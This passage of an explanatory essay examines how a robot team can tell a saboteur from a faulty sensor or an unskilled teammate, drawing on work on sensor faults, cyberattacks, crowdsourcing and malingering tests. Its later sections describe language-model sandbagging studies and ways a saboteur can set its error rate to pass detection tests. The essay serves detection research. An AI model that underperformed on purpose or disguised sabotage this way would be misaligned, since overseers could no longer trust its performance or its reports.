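Preferring the simpler explanation does not rule out a backwards planner. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Turning (*p*, *R*) into (−*p*, −*R*) requires only two minus signs, so the two pairs have nearly the same complexity in any reasonable programming language. The saboteur and the backwards friend are even harder to separate this way, since each needs one minus sign.

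Some useless explanations of D's behaviour are also very short. One is that D wants nothing and follows a script. Another is that D wants, at each moment, to do exactly what it does. Adding a few lines to the shortest program for D's behaviour produces either explanation. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

The weaker part of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these useless ones. They note that human biases are intricate, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate goals from errors. This is good evidence that the reasonable explanation is complex, but not that it is more complex than the behaviour it explains. It might be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. In that case, a preference for simplicity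 could favour it over the scripts, but that preference would still not separate the saboteur from the backwards friend.

Few real teammates plan exactly backwards, although a robot with reversed steering, or one whose signals have the opposite meaning, would come close. More often, opposite goals lead to the same action because of a false belief. In the paper's poker example, Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want Bob's money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and judge from his confident play that he has the tens. Her planning is sensible in both cases. Similarly, a false report that "aisle 7 is blocked" could come from a saboteur that knows the aisle is clear or from a well-meaning teammate with a dusty scanner.

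### What assumptions about skill restore

People judge each other's motives every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. The Bayes example relied on similar assumptions about how often faulty, unskilled and unconventional robots deviate.

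A common assumption is noisy rationality, under which an agent may make mistakes but chooses better actions more often. The probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its value multiplied by a skill parameter, β. An observer who knows β can work backwards from choices to values:

value of *a* − value of *b* = (1/β) × log [ probability of *a* / probability of *b* ]

Suppose D reports nine out of ten clear aisles as blocked. If β = 1, the formula gives log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so D values a false report 2.2 units more than a true one and looks like a saboteur. If β = −1, the same reports mean that D values a true report 2.2 units more and is the friend who plans backwards. B can rule out the friend just by assuming that β is positive, meaning that D tends to choose what serves its own goals.

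This assumption is modest, but a robot with a dusty scanner can still look like a saboteur under it. If the dust makes D report nine out of ten clear aisles as blocked, the formula again gives 2.2. To conclude that D is a saboteur, B must also assume that D knows the aisles are clear and that "blocked" means the same to both of them. Together, these assumptions rule out broken sensors, poor skill and unfamiliar conventions before B calculates anything.

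If the assumptions are wrong, the calculation still produces an answer, with no sign of the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong model of behaviour still yields a well-defined reward, which may not be the agent's own. B could therefore get a precise estimate of D's hostility when the only problem is dust.

One safeguard is to start from a known or assumed goal and estimate the agent's beliefs or skill from its behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone cannot determine both what an agent wants and what it believes, but an observer who knows the agent's reward may be able to infer its beliefs. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes studies that estimate people's skill or beliefs from tasks with known rewards. One estimated drivers' expertise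 by assuming that they wanted to avoid obstacles.

B could similarly watch D find its way to a charging station when D's battery is low. If D's scans are accurate then and wrong only when they guide its teammates, dust is a poor explanation for the errors. This test works only if D is trying to reach the charger, and a saboteur that expects to be tested could make mistakes on purpose.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) assumes that some of the players are approximately optimal. Even then, observing them under one fixed pair of policies may not provide enough equations to recover the exact reward. B only needs to know whether D favours or opposes the team objective, but inferring even that depends on assumptions about D's skill, beliefs and signals. A mistake in one of them can lead B to judge a friendly teammate to be a saboteur.

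## Sabotage or a faulty sensor

Sensors break in a limited number of ways, and engineers know many of them. Robot B can therefore check whether D's false reports look like the output of a broken scanner, as they should if a broken scanner is causing them.

When a reading looks wrong, operators of factories and power grids also have to work out whether the cause is sabotage or a fault. In *Next Generation Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Barbeau, Carle and colleagues (2019) looked at attacks on industrial plants and navigation systems and found that the attackers had all forged the measurements that a system uses to control itself. Even when somebody notices such an attack, it tends to look like an accidental error.

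### How sensors fail

In *Sensor Faults*, Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan examined readings from four real sensor networks, with records lasting from one day to six months. They looked for stuck values, noise and single spikes. A chlorophyll sensor in a lake began to report four to five times the true concentration because of a fault in the board that digitised its signal. A humidity sensor produced one reading about three times as high as the rest. An accelerometer's readings became noisier when its supply voltage fell from 6 volts to below 5.

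Simple rules can detect these shapes. If the readings in a window do not vary, the sensor is probably stuck. If they vary by more than a set threshold, it is noisy. A large jump between two successive readings is a spike.

Calibration errors are harder to find. They can shift every reading by a fixed amount, change how strongly the sensor responds, or make it drift over time. A thermometer that reads five degrees too high still shows warm days and cold nights, so nothing in its record looks odd. Sharma and colleagues say that detecting such errors is an open problem unless the observer knows the true values or has a model of what the sensor should report.

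Other faults are temporary, as when a GPS receiver loses its satellite signal in a tunnel or an overloaded network delivers measurements late (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2015, *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults*).

All of these faults come from how the part physically works. A low battery makes D's scanner noisy whether or not an urgent parcel is coming, and a fixed offset will sometimes shift a reading in a direction that does the team no harm. Sharma and colleagues also found no correlation between faults in space or time, so if two robots start to fail at the same moment, B should look for a common cause, which could be an attacker or a dusty corner of the warehouse.

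How common faults are depends on the installation. Faults affected less than 0.01% of the readings over six months in one of the networks, and close to 20% over three months in another. B would need the maintenance history of its own fleet to know how readily to blame a scanner.

Many attacks look like faults. *VeReMi* (2018) is a simulated data set of the messages cars send each other to report their positions. Its attackers falsify their positions in five ways, and an extended version adds further attacks, including delayed messages.

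| Shape of the bad data | A known innocent cause | Attacks of the same shape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stuck value | Faulty signal converter | Sending one preset position; behaving normally, then repeating the current position |
| Fixed offset | Calibration error | Adding a fixed amount to the true position |
| Noise | Low supply voltage | Sending random positions, either anywhere on the map or near the car |
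| Late data | Overloaded network | Delaying correct messages |

A frozen GPS receiver keeps repeating its last position, and so does an attacker that behaves normally and then pretends to have stopped. Another car cannot distinguish the fault from the attack using the position data alone.

### Which way the disturbance pushes

Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, use a different clue, which way a disturbance pushes the machine. An attacker who tampers with the machine's commands can push it only in directions that commands can push it, but a physical fault may push it in another direction.

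They describe the machine by its state *x*, a list of numbers such as D's speed and rate of turn. The state changes according to

rate of change of *x* = *Ax* + *Bu* + *η*

Here *u* is the command, the matrix *B* describes how commands affect the state, and *A* describes how the state changes without any input. The unknown input *η* is whatever else affects the state. An attacker who changes the command by *α* produces *η* = *Bα*. A fault of size *f* produces *η* = *Ef*, where *E* describes how the fault affects the state. Engineers can work out *E* in advance by analysing how the machine's parts fail.

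The first step is to estimate *η*. A simulated copy of the machine receives the same commands as the real one but drifts away from it because the simulation leaves out *η*. A correction term keeps pushing the copy back towards the measured state. Once the copy follows the real machine, the average correction must equal *η*, since nothing else is missing from the simulation. This works if *η* stays below a known limit and the correction is strong enough to overcome it.

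The second step is to measure how far the estimate lies from every disturbance that an attacker could cause, and how far it lies from every disturbance that the fault could cause. Roy and Dey's distinguishability metric is the difference:

metric = distance from *η* to the attack space − distance from *η* to the fault space

The value is positive when *η* is closer to the faults and negative when it is closer to the attacks. At zero, the method is inconclusive.

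In their example, the state has two components, *B* = (3, 2) and *E* = (2, 5). The possible attacks form a line through the origin in the direction (3, 2), and the possible faults form a line in the direction (2, 5). A fault of size 1 gives *η* = (2, 5). Its distance to the fault line is 0, and its distance to the attack line is

|3 × 5 − 2 × 2| / √(3² + 2²) = 11 / √13 ≈ 3.05

so the metric is about +3.05. An attack of size 1 gives *η* = (3, 2), which lies on the attack line, at a distance of 11 / √29 ≈ 2.04 from the fault line. The metric is then about −2.04.

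Roy and Dey simulated a slowly growing fault and an attack designed to drive both components of the state to 1. The metric had the right sign in both cases once the estimate had settled. It was zero or negative during the first 0.2 seconds of the fault, so anyone relying on it that early could have mistaken the fault for an attack. The two simulations show that the calculation works when *B* and *E* are known, but we can't infer from them how often it would go wrong on a real robot.

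The metric also shows only where the disturbance entered the machine, not whether anyone intended it. If D's steering motor is failing, the fault acts exactly where steering commands act, so its line coincides with the attack line and the metric is zero. A saboteur who pours sand into D's wheel bearings would probably produce a positive value, because the sand acts like any other fault in the bearings.

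### When an attack can pass for a fault

In a corollary about "fault-mimicking" attacks, Roy and Dey write that an attack is indistinguishable from a fault if there is a command change *α* = *B*†*Ef*. Here *B*† is the generalised inverse of *B*, which picks the command change whose effect comes closest to that of the fault.

Taken literally, this condition is too weak, because a closest command change always exists, even when it is not close. For the fault of size 1 in the example, the closest command change is *α* = 16/13, or about 1.23. Its effect is (3.69, 2.46), which is far from the fault's effect of (2, 5). The metric is about −2.51, so Roy and Dey's criterion would correctly classify it as an attack. Exact mimicry requires the fault's effect, *Ef*, to lie within the attack space, and an attacker who can push only along (3, 2) cannot produce (2, 5) at any strength.

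An attacker with a second, independent command channel could push this machine in any direction. The attack space would then be the whole plane, so every disturbance would be at distance 0 from it and the metric could never be positive. A real fault would score 0, and the slightest error in the estimate would cause it to be misclassified as an attack.

B is in this position when it has only D's reports. Suppose D reports on ten aisles. A compromised D can set each report as it likes, so it can send any list that a dusty scanner could have produced. It can also make its reports freeze, drift or become noisy just as a faulty scanner's would. Roy and Dey avoid the problem by assuming that nobody has corrupted the sensor measurements, and that a fault and an attack never occur together. Their method could help B if D's wheels were misbehaving and B could measure D's movements for itself. To judge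 D's reports, B needs evidence from a source that D does not control.

### Evidence from a second channel

One such source is the network that carries the reports. *CyPhERS* (Müller, Bao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that monitors physical readings and network traffic together. A forecasting model predicts the normal value of each quantity, and the system raises a flag when the average error over the last ten observations is at least 50% above the largest such average in normal operation. Each flag also records whether the value was too high or too low, and whether the data had frozen or gone missing.

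General rules then turn the combination of flags into a likely cause:

| Where flags appear | Signs of malicious traffic? | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical readings only | No | Physical failure |
| Network traffic only | Yes | Cyberattack |
| Network traffic only | No | Failure of the network or a device on it |
| Both | Yes | Cyberattack with physical effects |
| Both | No | Network or device failure with physical effects |

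Signs of malicious traffic include messages from an unknown device and connection requests that a known device does not normally make.

Müller and colleagues tried this on recordings from a laboratory system that pumps water between eight tanks. The recordings included 20 attacks, 3 leaks and 6 breakdowns of sensors or pumps. In one attack, an intruder intercepted the tank levels that two controllers were sending each other and altered them. A pump failed to start, one tank overfilled, and the next ran low. From the water levels alone, an operator might well have suspected a broken pump. The network traffic showed an unknown device communicating with both controllers, and flags for it appeared before the water levels became abnormal.

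Müller and colleagues report that the system identified every type of attack and fault in the recordings, and also detected disturbances that the data set's labels had missed. But the people who made the recordings launched the attacks from an extra computer connected to the network. A compromised D would send false readings over its usual radio, from its normal address and at its normal rate. The readings would raise physical flags with nothing odd in the traffic, so the rules would classify the problem as a physical failure.

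Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs and Physical Measurements*, follow a single measurement through an electricity network that includes small sources such as rooftop solar panels. They compare its value at the measuring device, in the network packet and in the control program's log. In their first case, all three values were 1,972,301.79, far outside the normal range. Nobody had changed the number in transit, so they diagnosed a fault. In the second case, the device had measured 1,156,739.53 but the packet and the log both contained 1,430,307.59, which meant somebody had altered the number on its way.

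In two further cases, an attacker changed values in the control program's memory. The measurement arrived intact, but a later calculation gave a result that did not follow from it. Ahsan and colleagues find where this happens by tracing which variables depend on the measurement and checking each one against the value it should have.

The fifth case was designed to make the method fail. The device was faulty and reported 1,972,301.79, but an attacker changed the value in the packet to 1,896,739.42. Because the numbers no longer matched, the analysis diagnosed false data and missed the fault, which would have remained even if an operator had blocked the attacker.

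The mistake arises because both causes were present. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems in a unified framework* (2026) warns that faults and attacks can mask each other, and recommends looking for both at once. It shows that measurements taken at the machine can help tell them apart. A fault makes the machine respond wrongly to the commands it receives, whereas an attack on the commands mainly makes it respond correctly to commands the controller never sent. The two effects are harder to separate when a fault has also changed how the machine responds.

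For a team, the more serious weakness is that these comparisons assume an honest device. If D invents a reading, the same number appears in its own record, in the packet and in B's log, and Ahsan and colleagues take that pattern to indicate a fault. Their method can clear D of suspicion when an outsider has altered its messages, but it does little to expose D if D made up the reading itself.

### What the other members observe

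B and C can also look at aisle 7 themselves. If both find it clear, D's report was false, and D cannot change that evidence. The hard part is estimating how many false reports a merely unreliable scanner would produce.

Park and colleagues give an example of a detector that makes no allowance for this. Four sensors measure the same quantity in three rounds. The detector assumes that at most one sensor has been compromised, and it labels any sensor as compromised if its reading is incompatible with what the rest support. By the end of the third round, it has labelled three of the four sensors as compromised, each for a single bad reading.

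Their alternative gives each sensor a margin of error and a quota of wrong readings. Suppose B measures the distance to a shelf to within 10 cm and D measures it to within 20 cm. If their readings differ by more than 30 cm, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose each sensor is also allowed one wrong reading in ten. If B and D disagree by that much three times in ten readings, at least one of them has exceeded its quota. If D's readings also conflict with C's this often, and the team has at most one bad member, D must be the bad one.

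This method raises no false alarms as long as the margins and quotas are right. But Park and colleagues count every sensor that exceeds its quota as "attacked", including one with permanent physical damage. They also leave attackers that stay within the quota to future work. The method therefore separates passing faults from lasting problems, such as a dusty scanner.

Other systems also infer malice from disagreement. The perception detector *MADE* compares what a partner shares with what the observer perceives. Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2023) reason that because the observer is honest, a large inconsistency should ideally mean that the partner is malicious. The detector works well against the attacks it was built for: on two driving data sets, cars using it detected objects almost as accurately as cars that knew in advance which partners were malicious, with losses of 1.27% and 0.28%.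 But it learns what is normal from honest partners with working sensors, so a car with a badly calibrated scanner could be inconsistent enough for the detector to remove it as an attacker.

A more ambitious approach models how the errors relate to the environment. Basile, Gupta and colleagues (2006), in *An Approach for Detecting and Distinguishing Errors versus Attacks in Sensor Networks*, used hidden Markov models, in which something unseen moves between states that each make certain readings more likely. They modelled how the environment and the corrupted data normally change, then used the models' structure to decide which type of error or attack was present. They demonstrated the method on a month of sensor readings from Great Duck Island.

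The structure of a sensor's errors might help distinguish sabotage from a fault. A stuck thermometer gives the same reading day and night, and one with a fixed offset is always wrong by the same amount. An attacker who wants to hide a fire has to change the readings when the fire starts but can leave them alone the rest of the time, so the errors depend on the environment in a way that neither fault explains. An attacker who does constant, indiscriminate damage would not leave this pattern.

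### What a classifier learns from labelled data

Instead of writing rules, engineers can train a program on past incidents labelled as faults or attacks. The quality of those labels limits how accurate the program can be, and they are often poor.

The vehicle data illustrates the problem. *MistralBSM* (2024) describes a detector based on the language model Mistral-7B and trained to classify messages from the extended VeReMi data. The paper lists all its classes of bad data as attacks, including constant positions and delayed messages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses the same family of data and describes the delays as deliberate. But a message that somebody held back can be identical to one delayed by a busy network. A program trained on these labels can learn to recognise late messages, frozen positions and random speeds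 very well without learning anything about their cause. It would probably report an attack if a car's GPS receiver froze.

Power-grid researchers have trained classifiers on measurements from both faults and attacks. Ahsan and colleagues object that serious incidents are rare and that the classes usually have very unequal numbers of examples. Suppose a training set contains 990 faults and 10 attacks. A program that labels everything a fault would be right 99% of the time but would never catch a saboteur. A single accuracy figure is of little use to B, which would need to know how many real faults the program labels as attacks and how many attacks it labels as faults.

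Even careful recordings can have wrong labels. In the water-tank data, one attack was labelled as targeting the link between a controller and a flow sensor, but the two do not communicate. Another was labelled as having no physical effect, although the level in one tank clearly changed. Müller and colleagues therefore judged a meaningful accuracy figure impractical and described their results case by case. Ahsan and colleagues give no accuracy figure for their method either, and plan to build a larger benchmark with an industry partner.

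Better labels would have to come from a source other than the classifier's input data. In the warehouse, a technician could open D's scanner after every flagged incident and record whether there was dust on the lens.

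## Sabotage or weak skill

A technician who opens D's scanner may find a clean lens and nothing broken. D could still be honest but bad at its job. No inspection would reveal this, because an unskilled teammate works exactly as its makers built it, so B has to judge from D's errors.

### What weak skill predicts

An unskilled agent should make more errors as decisions get harder. D has crude mapping software, so it should be right about empty aisles and wrong about cluttered ones. If it reports that empty aisles are blocked but describes cluttered ones accurately, weak skill is a poor explanation. Hard decisions are often important ones too, so B has to separate difficulty from stakes before relying on this clue.

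An unskilled agent that learns should also make fewer errors with practice. But many robots do not learn on the job, and a fixed policy keeps making the same mistakes, so a lack of improvement is only weak evidence of sabotage.

A teammate that lacks a skill should also do badly on similar tasks where nothing is at stake. If D maps the aisles perfectly at night, when no parcels are waiting, it has the skill that it seems to lack during the day. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a comparison of this kind from research on "sandbagging", the tendency of AI models to underperform on purpose. Researchers told a language model to answer wrongly if the right answer might provide dangerous information. The model gave wrong answers under that instruction but right ones when given control instructions, so it knew the right answers.

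Finally, an unskilled agent should do no worse than guessing, which gets half of all two-way decisions right on average. An agent that picks the wrong option much more than half the time either has some information about which option is right or holds a systematic false belief, which can make it reliably wrong even when it is doing its best.

### Scores worse than guessing

Suppose B checks 20 of D's reports against the aisles themselves, ten of which are clear and ten blocked. If D guesses by tossing a fair coin, each report has a 1/2 chance of being right, and there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of right and wrong reports. The probability of *k* or fewer correct reports is

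P(*k* or fewer) = [C(20, 0) + C(20, 1) + … + C(20, *k*)] / 2²⁰

where C(20, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* reports are right. For *k* = 4, the sum is 6,196 and the probability is 0.006.

| Correct reports out of 20 | Probability that a guesser does this badly |
| --- | --- |
| 4 or fewer | 0.006 |
| 5 or fewer | 0.02 |
| 6 or fewer | 0.06 |
| 7 or fewer | 0.13 |
| 8 or fewer | 0.25 |

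A score of 4 or fewer is strong evidence against guessing. A saboteur that knows the truth and lies 80% of the time has a 63% chance of scoring this low, about 107 times a guesser's chance. The invented fleet of 1,000 robots had ten unskilled robots for every saboteur. Even if all the unskilled robots were guessing, such a score would change those odds to about 11 to 1 in favour of sabotage. By comparison, a flag from the anomaly detector was only 1.8 times as probable for a saboteur as for an unskilled robot.

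A saboteur can choose its score to look like a guesser. Suppose a competent robot would get 18 of 20 reports right. A saboteur that gets 4 right deprives the team of 14 correct reports, and one that gets 8 right still deprives it of 10. Raising its score from 4 to 8 gives up less than a third of the damage, and a quarter of guessers would score 8 or lower. If the saboteur lies 60% of the time, it is only 1.5 times as likely as a guesser to score exactly 8.

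A longer record helps if the saboteur keeps lying at that rate, because a guesser has only about a 0.003 chance of getting 80 or fewer right out of 200. The test can't detect a saboteur that chooses to be right half the time, however long B keeps counting, and the team still loses eight correct reports in every 20.

The test also needs a balance of clear and blocked aisles. If all 20 were clear aisles with a pallet sticking out, D's crude software would call every one of them blocked and score zero. A guesser would do that less than once in a million tries, so B would conclude that D was lying, even though D is honest. With ten such aisles and ten that really are blocked, D would still report "blocked" every time but would score 10. On a balanced set, an agent that errs in only one direction scores at least half. To score lower, it has to call some clear aisles blocked and some blocked aisles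 clear, as would a saboteur or an honest robot that uses "blocked" to mean "clear".

### Feigned impairment

Psychologists use the same argument to detect malingering, in which people pretend to have lost their memory, sight or hearing. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) describes scores below chance as the best determinant of malingering. It also cites an estimate that feigned disability among adult claimants cost US social security $20 billion in 2011.

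In a forced-choice test, the examiner asks a series of two-answer questions and tells the examinee to guess when unsure. Somebody with no memory of an event should get about half the questions about it right. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, report that in laboratory studies the test catches 40% to 60% of people who feign and correctly clears about 95% of genuine performers. By those figures, a feigner is 8 to 12 times as likely to fail as a genuine performer. Passing is much weaker evidence, since about half of all feigners pass.

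Orthey and colleagues attribute the misses to feigners' beliefs about the test. About 40% think right answers would expose them, so they pick wrong ones and score below chance. Another 45–50% suspect that too many wrong answers would expose them, so they mix right and wrong answers to get about half right. Fewer than 5% answer correctly.

Clinicians have several ways to catch more people who fail on purpose. *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009) compared three tests in 1,032 people examined for alleged brain injury, toxic exposure or chronic pain, and found that people who took several tests were more likely to score below chance at least once. *Determination of the smoking gun of intent* (Binder and Chafetz, 2017) argues for loosening the threshold, so that a score counts as below chance if a guesser would do that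 badly up to 20% of the time, instead of 5%. On B's 20 reports, this would raise the cut-off from 5 correct to 7, and the share of guessers flagged from 2% to 13%.

In many clinical tests, honest examinees are not guessing, so false accusations should be rarer than that. Orthey and colleagues cite the psychologist Glenn Larrabee, who argues that most people in real clinical samples perform almost perfectly. B could likewise test D on aisles so simple that even the crudest honest robot gets them right. A score of 12 out of 20 would then be above chance but still hard to blame on weak skill. It would not prove sabotage, since D might have a fault. A human examinee might just not be trying, and *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* lists lack of engagement alongside malingering as a reason a test result may be invalid.

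### People who fake an average score

Feigners also have to decide which questions to get wrong, and their ideas about real impairment are often mistaken. Orthey and colleagues describe a case in which two psychologists, Hiscock and Hiscock, asked a patient to memorise a five-digit number and then pick it out from two alternatives. The patient had to wait five seconds in the first 24 trials, ten seconds in the next 24 and fifteen in the last 24. The task was so easy that a five-year-old scored above chance at all three intervals. The patient scored at chance after five seconds and below chance after the longer waits. He apparently assumed that someone with a bad memory would do worse after a longer wait.

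Greve and colleagues found a similar effect on a larger scale. On two of their three tests, the sections that merely seemed harder produced more below-chance scores. Loring, Larrabee and colleagues reviewed the test scores of 374 hospital patients and defined intentional distortion as scoring significantly below chance on the hard items.

Real difficulty has the opposite effect. In a study by Frederick and Foster that Orthey and colleagues describe, examinees had to find relationships among abstract figures in 100 trials, which ranged from very easy to practically impossible. Honest examinees' scores fell gradually towards chance as the trials got harder. Malingerers scored below chance on the easy trials and rose towards chance on the hard ones, presumably because they no longer knew which answer to avoid. A saboteur can easily make its errors follow how hard a task looks, so testing the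 prediction that errors rise with difficulty requires a measure of how hard the task really is for an honest agent.

Orthey and colleagues turned this into a test for people who randomise their answers. They told students to feign red/green blindness, gave them some information about the condition, and warned them that tests would follow. Each student then saw 100 pairs of squares, one red and one green, and had to click the green one. For about half the students, the colours also varied from solid to nearly transparent, which makes no difference to somebody who cannot tell red from green. Of the 79 students who followed the instructions, 73 reported mixing right and wrong answers on purpose. The researchers compared the students with simulated guessers.

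The total score was useless. With solid colours, it separated the students from the guessers no better than chance, and with varying colours the students tended to score slightly higher than the guessers. Two other measures did better:

- *Alternation*: people who try to look random switch between right and wrong answers about 60% of the time, when real guessing produces a switch about 50% of the time. Given one student and one guesser from the solid-colour test, this measure picked out the student 69% of the time.
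- *Response to apparent difficulty*: ten of the 36 students who saw varying colours let the strength of the colour influence their answers to a statistically significant degree, compared with 5% of simulated guessers. Six of the ten did better with strong colours and four did worse.

Most of the students in the varying-colour group still showed no significant bias. A robot would be harder to catch, because it can use a random number generator and lacks the human habit of switching too often. It may be more useful to check whether errors increase when a task only looks harder. A laser scanner works equally well in the dark, so an honest D with crude software should make the same errors whether the warehouse lights are on or off. A saboteur that used darkness as an excuse would make more errors with the lights off.

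### AI models told to underperform

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the below-chance test on three small language models answering multiple-choice questions. When told to underperform, none scored below chance in any of the four subjects tested. Two largely ignored the instruction. The third changed many of its answers, but mostly by favouring certain positions in the list of options, so it sometimes did better than before when the right answer was in one of those positions.

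Two of the models did fall below chance when asked for the least likely answer. They were able to avoid right answers, but didn't do so when told to underperform. Cacioli notes that larger models may behave differently. He also warns that a below-chance score means less for a language model than for a person, because the model could get one by following an instruction or through a quirk in how it produces answers.

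A change in which answer positions a model favours might reveal underperformance that a total score does not show. However, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) acknowledges that a sophisticated enough model could imitate both a weaker model's accuracy and its answer pattern. In all this work, the researchers knew which models had been told to do badly because they had given the instruction.

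### Estimating skill without an answer key

B can count D's errors only if it knows the right answers, and often nobody has checked the aisle. Organisations that pay crowds of online workers to label pictures or texts have the same problem. The classic solution comes from a medical problem in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979). It uses a procedure that Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure" to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records when the patient's true response is unknown.

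For labels with two possible values, it works as follows:

1. Take the majority's answer to each question as provisionally true.
2. Measure each worker's error rates against those answers.
3. Work out the answers again, giving each worker's label the weight that those error rates justify.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

In *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, Raykar and Yu describe each worker by two probabilities, α and β. In the warehouse, α would be the probability that D reports "blocked" when an aisle is blocked, and β the probability that it reports "clear" when the aisle is clear. By Bayes' rule, a "blocked" report multiplies the odds that the aisle is blocked by α / (1 − β).

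| Robot | α | β | Effect of "blocked" on the odds | α + β − 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competent | 0.9 | 0.9 | Multiplied by 9 | 0.8 |
| Guesses | 0.5 | 0.5 | None | 0 |
| Always reports "blocked" | 1 | 0 | None | 0 |
| Usually lies | 0.1 | 0.1 | Divided by 9 | −0.8 |

The guesser's reports carry no information, but the liar's carry as much as the competent robot's if B inverts them, which the procedure can do automatically. Raykar and Yu score workers by (α + β − 1)², which is 0 for a guesser and 0.64 for both the competent robot and the liar. They simulated ten good workers, ten random ones and ten who flipped their labels. The ten random workers ranked lowest, and the good and malicious workers were mixed together above them.

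Simple accuracy would be misleading here. If 95% of aisles are clear, a robot that always reports "clear" is right 95% of the time but gives B no information.

If a saboteur keeps to fixed error rates and B has estimated them correctly, the worst it can do is contribute nothing, because B would extract useful information from any consistent lies. Its best choice is then to behave like a guesser, which is also the best way to pass the below-chance test. Raykar and Yu call any worker with α + β below 1 malicious, but a worker who had honestly mixed up the two labels would get the same numbers.

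The procedure's result also depends on its starting point. The model fits the labels equally well if we reverse which answer it takes to be correct for every question and treat every truthful worker as a liar and every liar as truthful. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of the friend who plans backwards. Starting from the majority's answers leads to the correct solution only if most workers are honest.

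*Confident in the Crowd* (2021) tested how many saboteurs such methods can tolerate. The simulated crowd contained 40 normal workers, 5 experts and up to 40 adversaries. Two methods that estimate error rates kept their accuracy until about 35% of the workers were adversaries, although their results became more erratic. A weighted vote did badly and was less accurate than a simple majority vote when about 30% of the workers were adversaries.

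### Unreliable workers and adversaries

Real saboteurs need not have fixed error rates. A worker might label the first few tasks carefully to gain trust and the rest at random, or answer one way for some types of task and another way for others. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) therefore defines adversaries broadly. It assumes that the mistakes of honest workers, even unreliable ones, follow a regular probabilistic pattern, and it counts anyone who labels by some other strategy as an adversary.

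In the simpler algorithm by Jagabathula and colleagues, when workers disagree about a task, each side gets one penalty point, split equally among its members. A worker's reputation depends on its average penalty. If robots A, B and C report aisle 7 as clear and D reports it as blocked, D gets 1 point and the others get 1/3 each. If C were also a saboteur and backed D's false reports, all four would get 1/2 and the penalties would not distinguish saboteurs from honest robots, so the method needs an honest majority. Jagabathula and colleagues found that clever adversaries could defeat this version even when they were in the minority. They proved that a second version, which gives each side's whole point to one member and spreads these points as evenly as possible among the workers, withstands such attacks.

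They also proved where the separation fails. When adversaries give every task the same label, the simpler algorithm eventually identifies all of them and clears honest workers whose reliability is above average. It is not guaranteed to clear less reliable honest workers, because their labels are hard to distinguish from an adversary's. Even when the honest workers never make a mistake, *k* sophisticated adversaries can choose their labels so that nobody can tell them from *k* of the honest workers.

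Removing up to ten workers with bad reputations improved the accuracy of the inferred labels by 9.8% on average across five real data sets. That is a good reason to ignore those workers' labels, but it doesn't show that they meant harm. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about whether bad workers are too random or too repetitive, and that genuine workers sometimes behave like bad ones, for instance by failing attention checks.

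Agreement among the suspects may be another clue. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) estimates skill, intention and the difficulty of each task separately. It contrasts low-skilled workers, who tend to answer arbitrarily, with skilled ones, who agree with each other on most tasks. The same contrast could help B identify saboteurs, which need to know the truth to lie reliably. Two saboteurs that know which aisles are clear and always lie will give the same false reports, but two guessers will agree only half the time. This clue doesn't help against a lone saboteur, and it could lead B to suspect two honest robots that run the same crude mapping software, since they would make the same mistakes.

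### Unwilling or unable

People start to distinguish unwillingness from inability in infancy. In *Unwilling versus unable* (Behne, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005), a woman handed toys to infants but sometimes failed to deliver one, either because she was unwilling and teased the child with it or played with it herself, or because she was unable to, for instance when she accidentally dropped it. Infants aged 9, 12 and 18 months reacted more impatiently to the unwilling adult, reaching for the toy or looking away more. Six-month-olds showed no sign of making the distinction.

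Call, Hare and colleagues (2004), in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, found a similar result in chimpanzees without training them. The chimpanzees produced more behaviours and left the testing station earlier when a human was unwilling to give them food than when the human was willing but unable.

In both experiments, the infants got no toy and the chimpanzees got no food, whatever the cause, so they must have responded to how the adult behaved. B could likewise watch whether D picks up a parcel it has dropped, or corrects a report after passing the aisle again. But the unwilling adults did not hide their unwillingness, whereas a saboteur could drop parcels and pretend to struggle with them.

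Toddlers also judge a refusal to help more harshly when the agent could have helped easily. Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2015), in *Not So Innocent*, found that toddlers can tell agents apart by the time and effort they need to reach a goal, and prefer the ones who need less. When two agents both refused to help, the children still preferred the more competent one, but they inferred that the less competent one was nicer. B can likewise count D's false reports more heavily against it, but only if B has already seen D map similar aisles correctly.

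## Sabotage or an unfamiliar convention

Robot D may have a clean scanner and good mapping software and still mislead the team because its teammates interpret its signals differently than it intends. A skilled robot whose teammates read its signals backwards can mislead them every time, as a skilled liar would, while an unskilled robot gets some reports right by luck.

### One light, two codes

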